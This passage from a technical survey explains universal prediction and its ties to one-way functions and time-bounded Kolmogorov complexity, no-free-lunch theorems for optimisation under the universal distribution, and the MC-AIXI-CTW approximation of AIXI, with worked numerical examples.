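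For example, if one program in 1,024 prints an output that begins with x, a sample of 32 programs contains 0.03 such programs on average, and a sample of 8,192 contains 8. For at least two thirds of the hash functions, the estimate is within a factor of 8 of the true value. Impagliazzo and Levin also state that an efficient algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true value on almost all histories.

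The equivalence also covers slower algorithms, because the average time for universal extrapolation is polynomially related to the average time for inverting the hardest one-way function. A function might be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others, so the equivalence applies to each range of lengths separately.

The 1990 paper left the proofs for a later version. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) report in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that other researchers did not understand the 1990 paper's ideas well, and that their own proof was published in 2023. Their proof covers the average case, in which a short program first picks a source at random, for example by picking a generator's seed, and the predictor has to succeed for most picks.

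In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient algorithm computes time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity on average for random strings. The time-bounded complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. (It is different from Levin complexity, which is written Kt.) A computer can calculate K^t by brute force, but this takes exponential time.

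If t is long enough to run the generator, the generator's million-bit output has a K^t of at most 128 plus a constant, whereas a million coin flips almost always have a K^t close to a million. An algorithm that computed K^t for both kinds of string would therefore break the generator.

### A predictor for every efficient source

In their 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima require the predictor to succeed on every source, not just on most. The source is an unknown randomised program of s bits that prints m blocks of n bits each within t steps. Before each block, the predictor sees all the earlier blocks and prints a guess. Because the source may be random, the guess only has to have nearly the same probability distribution as the next block, given the history.

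The measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a bit is 1 with probability 0.70 and the predictor prints 1 with probability 0.75, the distance is 0.05. The predictor solves the task if, for every source of at most s bits, the distance in a randomly chosen round is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

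Hirahara and Nanashima assume that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can approximate time-bounded complexity. Given a string x of n bits and a time limit t, the algorithm must, with high probability, output a value between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). K^t(x) can exceed K(x) by about n bits, so the algorithm may fail to detect patterns that take more than t steps to produce.

The assumption is true if NP is easy on average, meaning that efficient algorithms can solve typical instances of problems whose answers are easy to check. This condition is weaker than P = NP, but the assumption still rules out one-way functions, because the algorithm would have to return a small number for the generator's million bits and almost a million for coin flips. Modern encryption therefore depends on the assumption being false.

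**A time limit alone is not enough.** Solomonoff suggested a time-bounded version of his method in 1964. The obvious way to build one is to replace M with the time-bounded universal distribution and condition on the whole history. Its forecasts would be accurate, because this distribution still dominates the source and the rest of Solomonoff's proof still applies.

These forecasts are hard to compute. The known sampling method takes time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is the number of bits by which its shortest program shrinks when the time limit is removed. A source of s bits can produce histories with a depth of about s. For example, the source might contain a table that a much shorter program could print, but only after an extremely long computation. If s is 1,000, the method may need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

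Hirahara and Nanashima divide the history into long blocks, each containing many of the original blocks. The completed long blocks become *advice*, text that every candidate program can read without having to print it. The unfinished block is the *context*, which a program's output must reproduce. The predictor samples programs that read the advice and print the context, and uses what they print next as its prediction. Most programs that can read a history do not continue it, but requiring them to reproduce the latest symbols selects those that have recently predicted well.

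The running time now depends on the depth of the context given the advice. Hirahara and Nanashima use their assumption to prove a chain rule for depth. The depths of the blocks, each measured given the blocks before it, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus O(log t) per block. A typical output of an s-bit source has depth of order s, so with s/log t blocks the average depth is O(log t), and the sampling time for an average block is polynomial in t. For example, if s is 1,000 and t is about a million, log₂ t is about 20, and using 50 blocks reduces the typical depth from the order of 1,000 to the order of 20.

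Chain rules of this kind hold for all strings when there is no time limit, but they can fail under a time limit if one-way functions exist. For example, a text that gives the product of two 1,000-bit primes and then the primes themselves takes about 2,000 bits to describe, because the primes determine the product. The product alone also takes about 2,000 bits. If factoring is hard, a fast program that has read the product still needs extra bits to print the primes, so the descriptions of the two parts are together longer than the description of the whole. Hirahara and Nanashima show that their chain rule for code lengths would by itself imply that one-way functions do not exist.

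Using old blocks as advice also reduces accuracy by O(log t) bits per block. With blocks of log t/(ε²δ) symbols, the loss is O(ε²δ) bits per symbol, which is small enough to be harmless. There are s/log t blocks, so the total is s/(ε²δ) rounds.

Hirahara and Nanashima have a second version, which needs many more rounds but runs in polynomial time for every δ. The table gives the number of rounds for both versions and a lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The example uses s = 1,000, one-bit blocks and ε = δ = 0.1.

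| | Rounds | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time version | s n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10¹⁴ | Polynomial in t |
| Version with fewer rounds | s/(ε²δ) | 1,000,000 | t^O(1/δ) |
| Minimum for any predictor | s/ε² + s/δ | 110,000 | Unlimited |

The version with fewer rounds must be given the total number of rounds in advance. It is also very slow for small δ. Even if the constant in the exponent is only 1, it takes 10⁶⁰ steps when δ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000.

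Part of the lower bound comes from sources that contain secret bits. A source of s bits can hold about s/2 of them and print one per round. For any predictor, some choice of these bits makes its forecasts bad in all of those rounds. If s is 1,000, the predictor has 500 bad rounds and needs at least 5,000 rounds in total to keep the bad ones below 10%.

The polynomial-time version starts with blocks, about three quarters of which are easy, meaning shallow enough to predict quickly. It merges neighbouring easy blocks, which at least halves the number of blocks, and then repeats. After log₂(1/δ) repetitions, at most a fraction δ of the original blocks have never been easy. The predictor mixes the forecasts from all the stages. It cannot compute a block's depth, because depth depends on the uncomputable K, so it identifies easy blocks by a code length that it can estimate efficiently.

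*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists as an open problem whether, under the same assumption, a predictor can run in polynomial time and use about s/(ε²δ) rounds.

### As good as any efficient predictor

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result that needs no unproven assumption. They construct a family of polynomial-time next-bit predictors, one for each accuracy ε and exponent c, which controls the running time. If efficient predictors exist for a source at every fixed accuracy, then for each ε some member of the family succeeds too. Success means that on long enough sequences the forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities, except with probability at most ε over the choice of round and history. The user must choose a large enough c, but the predictor needs no other information about the source.

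These predictors again use older blocks as advice, but their blocks have a fixed length, which keeps the context short enough for trial and error. The predictor runs random programs, which can read the advice, until one prints an output that begins with the context. It then predicts the bit that comes next in that output. For a 9-bit context, this takes about 2⁹ = 512 attempts, times a constant.

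The constants can be enormous. A random program generally has to contain a good predictor to predict a block well, which adds the predictor's length to the code for every block. If the predictor has 100 bits and the acceptable loss is 0.01 bits per symbol, the blocks would need to be about 10,000 bits long. Reproducing part of such a block by trial and error could take up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that their algorithm may be too slow to be practical.

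**Prediction and compression.** In the same theorem, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that efficient next-bit prediction at every constant accuracy is possible exactly when the source is prequentially compressible. A prequential code compresses a sequence block by block, and the code for each block may use all the earlier blocks, which the receiver has already decoded. The entropy of a source is essentially the shortest average code length possible for someone who knows the source. A source is prequentially compressible if, for every fixed ε, a prequential code with some block length and polynomial time limit has an expected length for N bits within εN of their entropy.

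Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The sender and receiver begin with the interval from 0 to 1. For each bit, they divide the current interval in proportion to the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1, and keep the part that belongs to the actual bit. The length of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the predictor assigned to the actual bits. The sender transmits enough binary digits to identify this interval. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 actual bits, the code takes about 152 bits plus a small constant.

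The receiver has to reproduce the sender's forecasts exactly, which is a problem if the predictor uses randomness. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, the sender picks a small random shift and includes it in the code. Both sides add the shift to their estimates and round the results, so they almost always get the same numbers.

Conversely, if the codes are short, random programs with access to the earlier blocks print the next block with nearly the right probabilities, so one can find a continuation by trial and error.

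Ordinary compression methods do not detect every simple pattern. The survey's example is the sequence formed by writing the binary numbers in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A short program prints it, but the classic compression algorithm LZ78 does not asymptotically compress it.

The theorem does not break cryptography, because it guarantees success only on sources that some efficient predictor can learn. With a random 128-bit seed, the generator's output has an entropy of at most 128 bits, so for ε = 0.01 a prequential code that learns the source can use at most 10,128 bits to encode a million. If the generator is secure, every efficient prequential code needs almost a million bits, and no efficient predictor, including Hirahara and Nanashima's, does better than guessing.

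The diagonal argument does not contradict the theorem either. For each predictor in the family, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it, but the program needs more time than the predictor does. A predictor in the family with a larger exponent can learn that sequence.

Hirahara and Nanashima relate the theorem to Blier and Ollivier's 2018 finding that deep learning models compress their training data very well under prequential coding, despite their huge numbers of parameters. The theorem does not show that any such model is close to optimal. It also covers only next-bit prediction at constant accuracy, and whether the equivalence extends to long blocks remains open.

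### Weaker forms of learning

Secure cryptography rules out much more than universal prediction. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes five kinds of efficient learning, in which each makes the next possible:

| Kind of learning | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Predicts the next block from any efficient source |
| Distribution learning | Uses independent samples to build a program that produces similar ones |
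| Agnostic learning | Predicts labels almost as well as the best rule of limited size, even if no rule fits perfectly |
| PAC learning with queries | Learns any rule of limited size from examples, and may also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses |
| Heuristic learning | Predicts slightly better than chance, on average over randomly generated rules and inputs |

For example, an extrapolator can learn a distribution from independent samples by treating them as a sequence. The next sample has the same distribution whatever the history, so the extrapolator's guesses imitate that distribution well.

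One-way functions make even heuristic learning impossible, because they can be used to build pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can distinguish it from a random function, even by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. A learner that predicted its value on new inputs slightly better than chance could be used to tell the two apart.

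If efficient algorithms can approximate time-bounded complexity, all five kinds of learning are possible. According to the survey, these limits are compatible with the practical success of machine learning. They concern learners that can handle every rule computable by a polynomial-size circuit, and nobody has shown that practical systems can do that.

### What access to a sampler buys

A learner can sometimes predict a property of a process's outputs without being able to predict the outputs themselves. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees a series of inputs X₁, X₂, … and predicts a label for each before seeing the correct one. The inputs may depend on one another in any way, but a fixed rule determines the labels. For example, a pseudorandom generator might produce the inputs, and the label might be 1 whenever the input exceeds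 an unknown threshold. The learner cannot efficiently predict the next input, but it can learn the threshold.

If an adversary chooses the inputs, even threshold rules are impossible to learn. Voitovych and colleagues show that a simulator, a program that generates sample series resembling the real one, can remove this obstacle. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have d = 1. With N simulated series from an exact simulator, the expected number of errors over T rounds is at most of the order of

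d log₂ T + dT/N.

For a threshold and a million rounds, a million simulated series give a bound of about 21, times a constant.

When the source is unknown, the time-bounded universal distribution can act as the simulator. It is easy to sample from, since this only requires running random programs for a limited time. A single algorithm can therefore learn any class with a fixed VC dimension under every source that runs within a given polynomial time, with a share of errors that tends to zero. The algorithm needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with given labels.

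This guarantee may take an extremely long time to become useful. An inexact simulator adds dD + DT/log₂(1 + N/T) to the bound, where D is the relative entropy of the real source with respect to the simulator. If D is 100 and N is T², the last term is about 100T/log₂ T, which is larger than T until T exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. Voitovych and colleagues show that this trade-off between the number of samples and the accuracy of the simulator is essentially unavoidable.

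A conditional simulator, which can continue any given history, is much more powerful. An algorithm that uses one makes at most on the order of √(dT(1 + D)) more errors than the best rule in the class, even if no rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. For d = 1, D = 100 and a million rounds, this is about 10,000 extra errors, or 1% of the rounds. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, given a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule.

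But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can sample such continuations from the universal distribution. Conditional simulation is still feasible for some narrower families of sources, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus Gaussian noise.

### Agents that choose their actions

Choosing which data to collect does not overcome cryptographic hardness. Suppose an agent can enter any inputs into a pseudorandom function and see one bit of output for each. It then gets a reward for each output it guesses correctly on new inputs. Impagliazzo and Levin point out that an observer who can query such a function still learns nothing useful about it without the key or enormous computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power could identify a 128-bit key from about 150 outputs.

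Hirahara and Nanashima's positive results do not directly apply to agents, because their sources do not respond to the predictor. An agent also has to plan, which can be hard even if prediction is easy. For example, an environment might display a number y and give a reward if the agent's next 128 actions form a string x with f(x) = y, for some known, easily computed function f. The agent can predict the reward for a given x by computing f, but it has to invert f to get the reward.

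If time-bounded complexity is easy to approximate, f cannot be one-way, so an efficient agent could solve typical cases in which the environment chose x at random and computed y from it. It is unknown whether the same assumption would make all NP problems easy on average. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists this among the central open problems, because a positive answer would mean that being able to measure compressibility is enough for efficient planning as well as efficient prediction.

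## Optimising unknown functions across all tasks

Finding an input that gives a desired output is even harder when the function is unknown. In black-box optimisation, an optimiser looks for the point where an unknown function is largest, and it can learn about the function only by evaluating it one point at a time. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give the example of drug design, where the points are mixtures of chemicals, the value is the patient's chance of recovery, and every test is expensive.

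The target function f assigns each point in a finite domain X a value in a finite range Y. The optimiser picks one point at a time, sees its value and never repeats a point. Its record of points and values so far is the search trace, which is the complete history in this setting. The result vector contains only the values, in the order the optimiser saw them. For example, the trace (x₂, 0), (x₁, 1), (x₃, 0) has the result vector 010. The optimisation time is the number of evaluations up to and including the first one that gives the largest value in Y. In the example, it is 2 if the largest value in Y is 1. This measure ignores the computation needed to choose each point.

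### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all optimisers perform equally well on average over all functions from X to Y. Every optimiser produces a given result vector on the same number of functions, so any performance measure based on the result vector has the same average for every optimiser.

There are only eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, so a table can cover them all. Optimiser A always evaluates x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order. Optimiser B starts with x₂. If the value there is 1, B evaluates x₃ and then x₁. Otherwise, it evaluates x₁ and then x₃. The function that is 0 everywhere never reaches 1, so it counts as taking three evaluations.

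| f(x₁), f(x₂), f(x₃) | A's result vector | A's time | B's result vector | B's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 3 | 000 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 3 | 001 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 1 | 010 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Each optimiser produces each of the eight result vectors exactly once, so both have a total time of 14 and an average of 1.75. B is faster on two functions, A is faster on two others, and they tie on the rest.

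The same thing happens on every finite domain, because anyone who knows the optimiser can work out the function from the full result vector. The optimiser's first point is fixed, and the first entry gives the function's value there. That value determines the second point, the second entry gives the value there, and so on. Different functions therefore produce different result vectors. There are exactly as many possible result vectors as functions, so each vector appears once.

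Hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring point, therefore finds a maximum no faster on average than hill descending, which moves to the worst. The theorem also covers optimisers that choose points at random. An optimiser that beats random search on some set of functions must therefore do worse than it on the rest.

Two optimisers with the same average performance can still perform differently on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready point out that one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many.

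### The exact condition

The theorem does not need all functions to be equally likely. The histogram of a function records how many points have each value, and later authors call a probability distribution over functions block uniform if any two functions with the same histogram have the same probability. Igel and Toussaint prove in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisers perform equally well by every measure if and only if the distribution meets this condition. They call this a non-uniform version of the theorem.

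The eight functions above form four blocks, according to whether they contain zero, one, two or three 1s. The theorem still holds if the three functions with a single 1 have a total probability of 90%, as long as each has 30%. This is because a function's result vector contains the function's values in some order, so each optimiser produces every arrangement within a block exactly once.

For the converse, suppose that f and g have the same histogram but f is more probable. Some fixed order of evaluation lists the values of f as a vector R, and another lists the values of g as the same vector. The first order produces R exactly when the target is f, and the second exactly when the target is g. The first is therefore more likely to produce R, so the two orders differ in expected performance under any measure that rewards R alone.

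Unequal probabilities within a block can also affect the optimisation time. Suppose exactly one of three points has the value 1, with probability 0.5 for x₃, 0.3 for x₂ and 0.2 for x₁. Searching in the order x₃, x₂, x₁ takes 1.7 evaluations on average, and the reverse order takes 2.3. If each point had probability 1/3, every order would take 2.

If the target comes from a particular set of functions, all equally likely, block uniformity requires the set to be closed under permutation. This means that it must contain every rearrangement of each of its functions. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint show that very few sets have this property. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With eight points and two values, their formula gives a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (They print a figure below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which does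 not match the formula.)

The closed sets might be the ones that people care about, so this count alone does not show that the theorem is irrelevant in practice. Igel and Toussaint therefore add an argument about neighbouring points. Suppose temperatures along a road range over 10 degrees, but neighbouring points never differ by more than 1 degree. Rearranging the temperatures can put the coldest next to the warmest, which breaks the 1-degree limit, so the set of such temperature profiles is not closed. A limit on the number of local minima can have the same effect.

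### Whether all functions are equally likely

Treating all functions as equally likely is a strong assumption, even though the usual reason for it is a lack of prior knowledge. Almost all functions, like almost all strings, are incompressible noise. Choosing a function uniformly amounts to flipping a separate coin for each point, so the values already seen give no information about the others. Rathmanner and Hutter find this absurd as a description of any real situation.

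Wolpert and Macready agree that practical problems do not come from a uniform distribution, but they argue that an optimiser can exploit the structure of real problems only if its designer knows what that structure is. They support this by proving that all optimisers perform equally well on average over all possible distributions on functions, just as they do over all functions. Merely knowing that the true distribution is not uniform therefore gives no reason to prefer one optimiser to another.

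A reply to them has to name a particular distribution and defend it. Everitt and colleagues propose the universal distribution over functions, which is

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f | X, Y)).

Here K(f | X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints the values of f at all points, given X and Y. The factor c makes the probabilities add up to 1 and always lies between 1 and a fixed constant. The distribution weights functions as the Legg–Hutter measure weights environments. Like M, m can also be defined, up to a constant factor, by running the reference machine on coin flips. Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown program generated the target, a uniform choice over programs is more natural than a uniform choice over functions. The distribution favours structure but no particular kind of structure, although the reference machine affects which functions count as simple.

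### A small free lunch

Everitt and colleagues prove that the universal distribution is not block uniform if the domain is large enough. Let f be 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else. A short program can print f however many points there are. Let g also have a single 1, but at a point whose position has no short description, so that the shortest program for g has at least log₂|X| − 1 bits. Such a point always exists, because there are too few short programs to describe every point. If the program for f takes 30 bits, f is more probable than g on any domain with more than 2³¹ points (about 2.1 billion). With 2⁴⁰ points, f is at least 512 times as probable. Igel and Toussaint's theorem then implies that some optimisers perform better than others by some measure. Matthew Streeter had shown in 2003 that such an advantage exists, but under much more technical conditions.

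The advantage extends to optimisation time. The proof compares two optimisers that behave identically except in one case. Both leave the first point and a few points without short descriptions until the end. If every other value is 0, one optimiser tries the first point next, and the other tries a point without a short description. On a large domain X, the first point is more likely to have the maximum, so the optimiser that tries it next does better on average. The proof keeps the range Y fixed while X grows, so how large X must be may also depend on Y. The guaranteed gain is at most one evaluation, and only at the end of an almost complete search.

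Much larger gains are possible for particular domains, but Everitt and colleagues show that these gains cannot change how the optimisation time grows. Under the universal distribution, every computable optimiser has an expected optimisation time of at least a constant fraction of |X|.

The proof constructs a function on which the optimiser does as badly as possible:

1. Take the optimiser's program and add a routine that simulates it on every function from X to Y.
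2. Print the first function for which the optimiser finds the maximum only at its last evaluation. Such a function always exists, because every optimiser can produce every result vector.
3. The combined program is longer than the optimiser's by a constant number of bits, however large X is. The universal distribution therefore gives this bad function at least a fixed probability p.
4. The optimiser takes |X| evaluations on this function, so its expected time over all functions is at least p|X|.

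Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this result. If the optimiser's program has 100 bits, p is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even for a domain of 10³⁰ points, the bound then guarantees less than one evaluation. The bound also allows large differences between optimisers, since each has its own constant.

### Needles in a haystack

The argument above requires simulating the optimiser, so it does not apply to incomputable ones. These matter in theory because the optimiser with the lowest expected time under the universal distribution is incomputable. Everitt and colleagues address this case using needle-in-a-haystack functions, which equal 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else.

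Suppose that every point is equally likely to be the needle. Until the optimiser finds it, every value is 0, so the optimiser never learns anything that could change its plans. It therefore follows a fixed order, and the needle is equally likely to be at each place in that order. The expected time is

(1 + 2 + … + |X|) / |X| = (|X| + 1)/2.

For 2²⁰ (1,048,576) points, every optimiser takes 524,288.5 evaluations on average. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), the best expected time that any randomised optimiser can guarantee for every position of the needle is also (|X| + 1)/2.

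Needle functions are nevertheless simple. A program for one needs only the needle's position, which takes about log₂|X| bits, and a fixed routine that prints 0s and a single 1. With 2²⁰ points, the position takes 20 bits, whereas a program for a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million. If the routine takes b bits, the universal distribution gives each needle function a probability of at least about 2^(−b)/|X|. This is 2^(−b) times its probability under the uniform distribution over needle functions, so the universal distribution dominates the uniform one.

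Leaving out all other functions can only lower the expected time, because no time is negative. Hence, for every optimiser, computable or not,

expected optimisation time ≥ 2^(−b) × (|X| + 1)/2, approximately.

No optimiser takes more than |X| evaluations, so no optimiser can do better or worse than linear growth in |X|. But the constant factor can again be very small. If b is 50 and X has 2²⁰ points, the needle functions add only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ evaluations to the bound.

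The more maxima a function has, the sooner a search can expect to find one. Igel and Toussaint report that if n points have the largest value and all arrangements are equally likely, the expected number of evaluations to find one is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the number of points in the domain. In a domain of a million points, that is about 500,000 evaluations for one maximum, 100,000 for nine and 10,000 for 99.

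### Why simplicity is enough for prediction but not for optimisation

A predictor that receives the values of a needle function in order can predict 0 every time and make only one mistake in a million symbols. Solomonoff's bound allows slightly more mistakes, but still only about as many as there are bits in the function's program. The needle's position may be unpredictable, but the predictor gets it wrong only once. An optimiser, however, is judged by how many evaluations it makes before it finds the needle, and correctly predicting that each of those values will be 0 does not reduce that number.

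Everitt and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exploration, which also causes problems for AIXI. An optimiser has to choose between testing points that may reveal more about the function and testing points where the maximum is likely to be. In a finite domain, it also has less time to benefit from what it has learned.

How much an optimiser can learn depends on whether low values indicate where the high ones are. In needle functions they don't, but in other sets of functions they can. For example, three equally likely functions on the points x₁, x₂ and x₃ might have the values (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Checking the points in any fixed order takes 2 evaluations on average to find the value 2. If an optimiser instead starts with x₁ and uses the result to choose the next point, it needs only 5/3 evaluations on average, because a 1 at x₁ means that the maximum is at x₃ and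 a 0 means that it is at x₂.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies this effect for methods that search for programs and see only how well each candidate scores. He defines the coupling width of a problem as the largest number of program fields, such as the choice of an operation, that must change together before the score moves. In one family of problems there are k unknown fields with two options each, and the score improves only when a whole block of κ fields is right. For a random target, the best possible search by score needs 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2 evaluations on average. With 20 fields, the numbers are as follows:

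| Fields per block | Evaluations on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 524,288.5 |

In every row, the answer is a random choice among the same 2²⁰ candidates, so it takes about 20 bits to describe. The rows differ only in the feedback. The last row is the earlier needle problem, with the same average.

Silva also proves what he calls a conservation law. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge that a designer builds into a search at most halves the number of candidates left to score. If the shortest program for a sequence has 60 bits and the designer supplies 40, the search may still have to score about a million candidates in the worst case, ignoring smaller terms. The law requires, among other things, that the score show only whether a candidate reproduces the sequence exactly. It limits how much built-in knowledge can shorten the search on each problem,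 whereas the no-free-lunch theorem concerns an average over all functions. The law applies only to searches that rely on scores. For a related family of problems, Silva shows that a method that reads the sequence itself can find each hidden field with a few arithmetic operations.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone cannot measure how hard a function is to optimise, and they leave finding a better measure to future work. Coupling width is one candidate measure for program search, but Silva's lower bound applies to the worst case, and some problems with the same width are much easier.

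### The comparison with supervised learning

Supervised learning, in which a learner sees the correct labels of some objects and has to label the rest, has its own no-free-lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that if there are two possible labels and all labellings are equally likely, every learner mislabels half of the unseen objects on average. Under the same assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

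Replacing the uniform distribution with Solomonoff's prior does not help much by itself. Lattimore and Hutter prove only that, with a fixed number of unseen objects and a large enough total, some learner has an error rate below one half. They call this result "extremely weak". They get a much stronger one for a learner that picks the simplest labelling that fits the training data. If the objects have a simple description and the training data are a small, well-spread share θ of n objects, the error rate on the others is at most about

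2K / (nθ),

where K is the complexity of the true labelling given the objects. For example, with a million objects, 10% of them labelled, and a labelling of 1,000 bits, the error rate is at most about 2%, ignoring additive constants.

Well-spread training data are essential. Suppose the objects are the 16 strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. A learner trained on 0000 to 0111 sees only the label 0, so it probably labels everything 0 and gets the other eight strings wrong. Picking the training strings by coin toss usually prevents this.

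The bound on the error rate shrinks as n grows, whereas the expected time to find a maximum grows with |X|. The difference arises because an optimiser's only goal is to find the maximum, while a learner can miss it with little effect on its error rate. If one point in a million is labelled 1, a learner that labels everything 0 makes at most one mistake. Lattimore and Hutter also note that optimisation is more complicated because an optimiser's choices affect what it observes next. Their learner, like the best optimiser, is still incomputable.

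Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) look for the same preference for simplicity in practical systems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They first derive a no-free-lunch theorem from incompressibility. A classifier that assigns high probabilities to the correct labels can be used to compress them by arithmetic coding, but random labels can almost never be compressed. On a million random binary labels, a classifier whose program is 10,000 bits long will therefore almost always have a loss of at least about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for random guessing.

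Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried, even after counting the description of the network in the total. They also rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images for networks designed for computer vision. A bound based on the compressed network's size still accounted for most of its accuracy on new data. The language model GPT-3 and even randomly initialised language models assigned more probability to simple number sequences. These findings support the claim that one learner can handle many real tasks, but not that any learner can handle all of them.

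Language models have become much more capable since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and researchers have also used them for optimisation, which gives the search a prior learned from text. In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), for example, a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a numerical solver sets the parameters. According to the paper, the method cannot be a universal optimiser, but it should do well if good structures resemble the model's training data and tuning the parameters makes a real difference. The method only tied with its rivals where tuning mattered little, including on one routing problem and two standard test functions.

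### What the theorems leave open about real tasks

The no-free-lunch theorem allows some optimisers to be better than others on a restricted family of tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Wolpert and Macready say that years of research on that problem have produced algorithms that suit the cases people want to solve. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) concludes that researchers should look for the best algorithm for a class of problems, since no algorithm is best for all problems.

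If the theorem's condition fails, at least two optimisers must differ by some measure, though perhaps very slightly. This does not show that a particular optimiser is good. Useful results need a more specific assumption. For example, *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a relation between the values of neighbouring points that, in certain circumstances, makes local search faster than blind search.

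The choice of test problems can create such differences. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) compared all 24 fixed orders of searching four points on all 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to those points. The results on the full set were consistent with the theorem. When he built new sets from sums and differences of the same functions, some orders consistently ranked above others. A ranking on one set of test problems is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on another, as Wolpert and Macready also warned.

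The theorem covers only optimisers that learn about a function from its values at complete solutions, so Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which also evaluate partial solutions. They count only distinct evaluations, but many real algorithms keep no record of the points they have visited and may evaluate them again. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that these revisits break the symmetry the theorem needs, so such algorithms can differ in performance even when averaged over all functions.

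It is less clear whether the no-free-lunch theorem applies to continuous domains. *From Performance to Understanding* states that it does not, because continuous functions cannot satisfy its assumptions. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious and say that whether free lunches appear depends on how one extends the theorem. Wolpert and Macready point out that the domain and range are both finite on a digital computer anyway.

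## Programs that approximate the universal agent

AIXI predicts with a mixture that no computer can calculate and plans with a search over futures that takes exponential time, so a working program has to replace both. AIXItl and the speed priors stay close to the theory but are far too slow to use. The approximations researchers have tested either use a much smaller class of hypotheses or train a neural network to imitate the mixture.

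### Context trees and sampled futures

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The agent replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context tree weighting (CTW) and its exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random.

CTW predicts a sequence of bits. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that maps at most the last D bits, called the context, to a probability for the next bit. If a zeros and b ones have followed the same context, the probability of a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). A tree whose shape takes c bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^(−c), so simpler trees start with more weight, as in ξ.

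For D = 1 there are only two trees, one ignoring the last bit and one using it, and they start with equal weight. After the sequence 010101010, with the first bit serving only as context, the tree that uses the last bit is 70 times as probable as the other. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next bit being 1, while the other tree assigns 0.5, so the mixture assigns about 0.894.

The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D, but CTW does not have to list them. It stores the counts for every context in one large tree and combines them from the bottom up:

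P(node) = ½ × (the node's own estimate) + ½ × P(child 0) × P(child 1).

At the root, this gives exactly the weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so an update takes about D steps.

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes its actions and percepts as bits. It adds the action bits to the context without updating any counts, so it never treats its own choices as evidence.

To choose an action, the agent simulates many futures, each m cycles long:

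1. Starting from the real history, it picks actions by the rule below and draws percepts from the CTW mixture.
2. When it reaches a history that it has not simulated before, it adds that history to its search tree.
3. It takes random actions for the remaining cycles.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for every history along the way.

In step 1, it picks the action with the highest value of

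(average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C × √(ln T / Tₐ),

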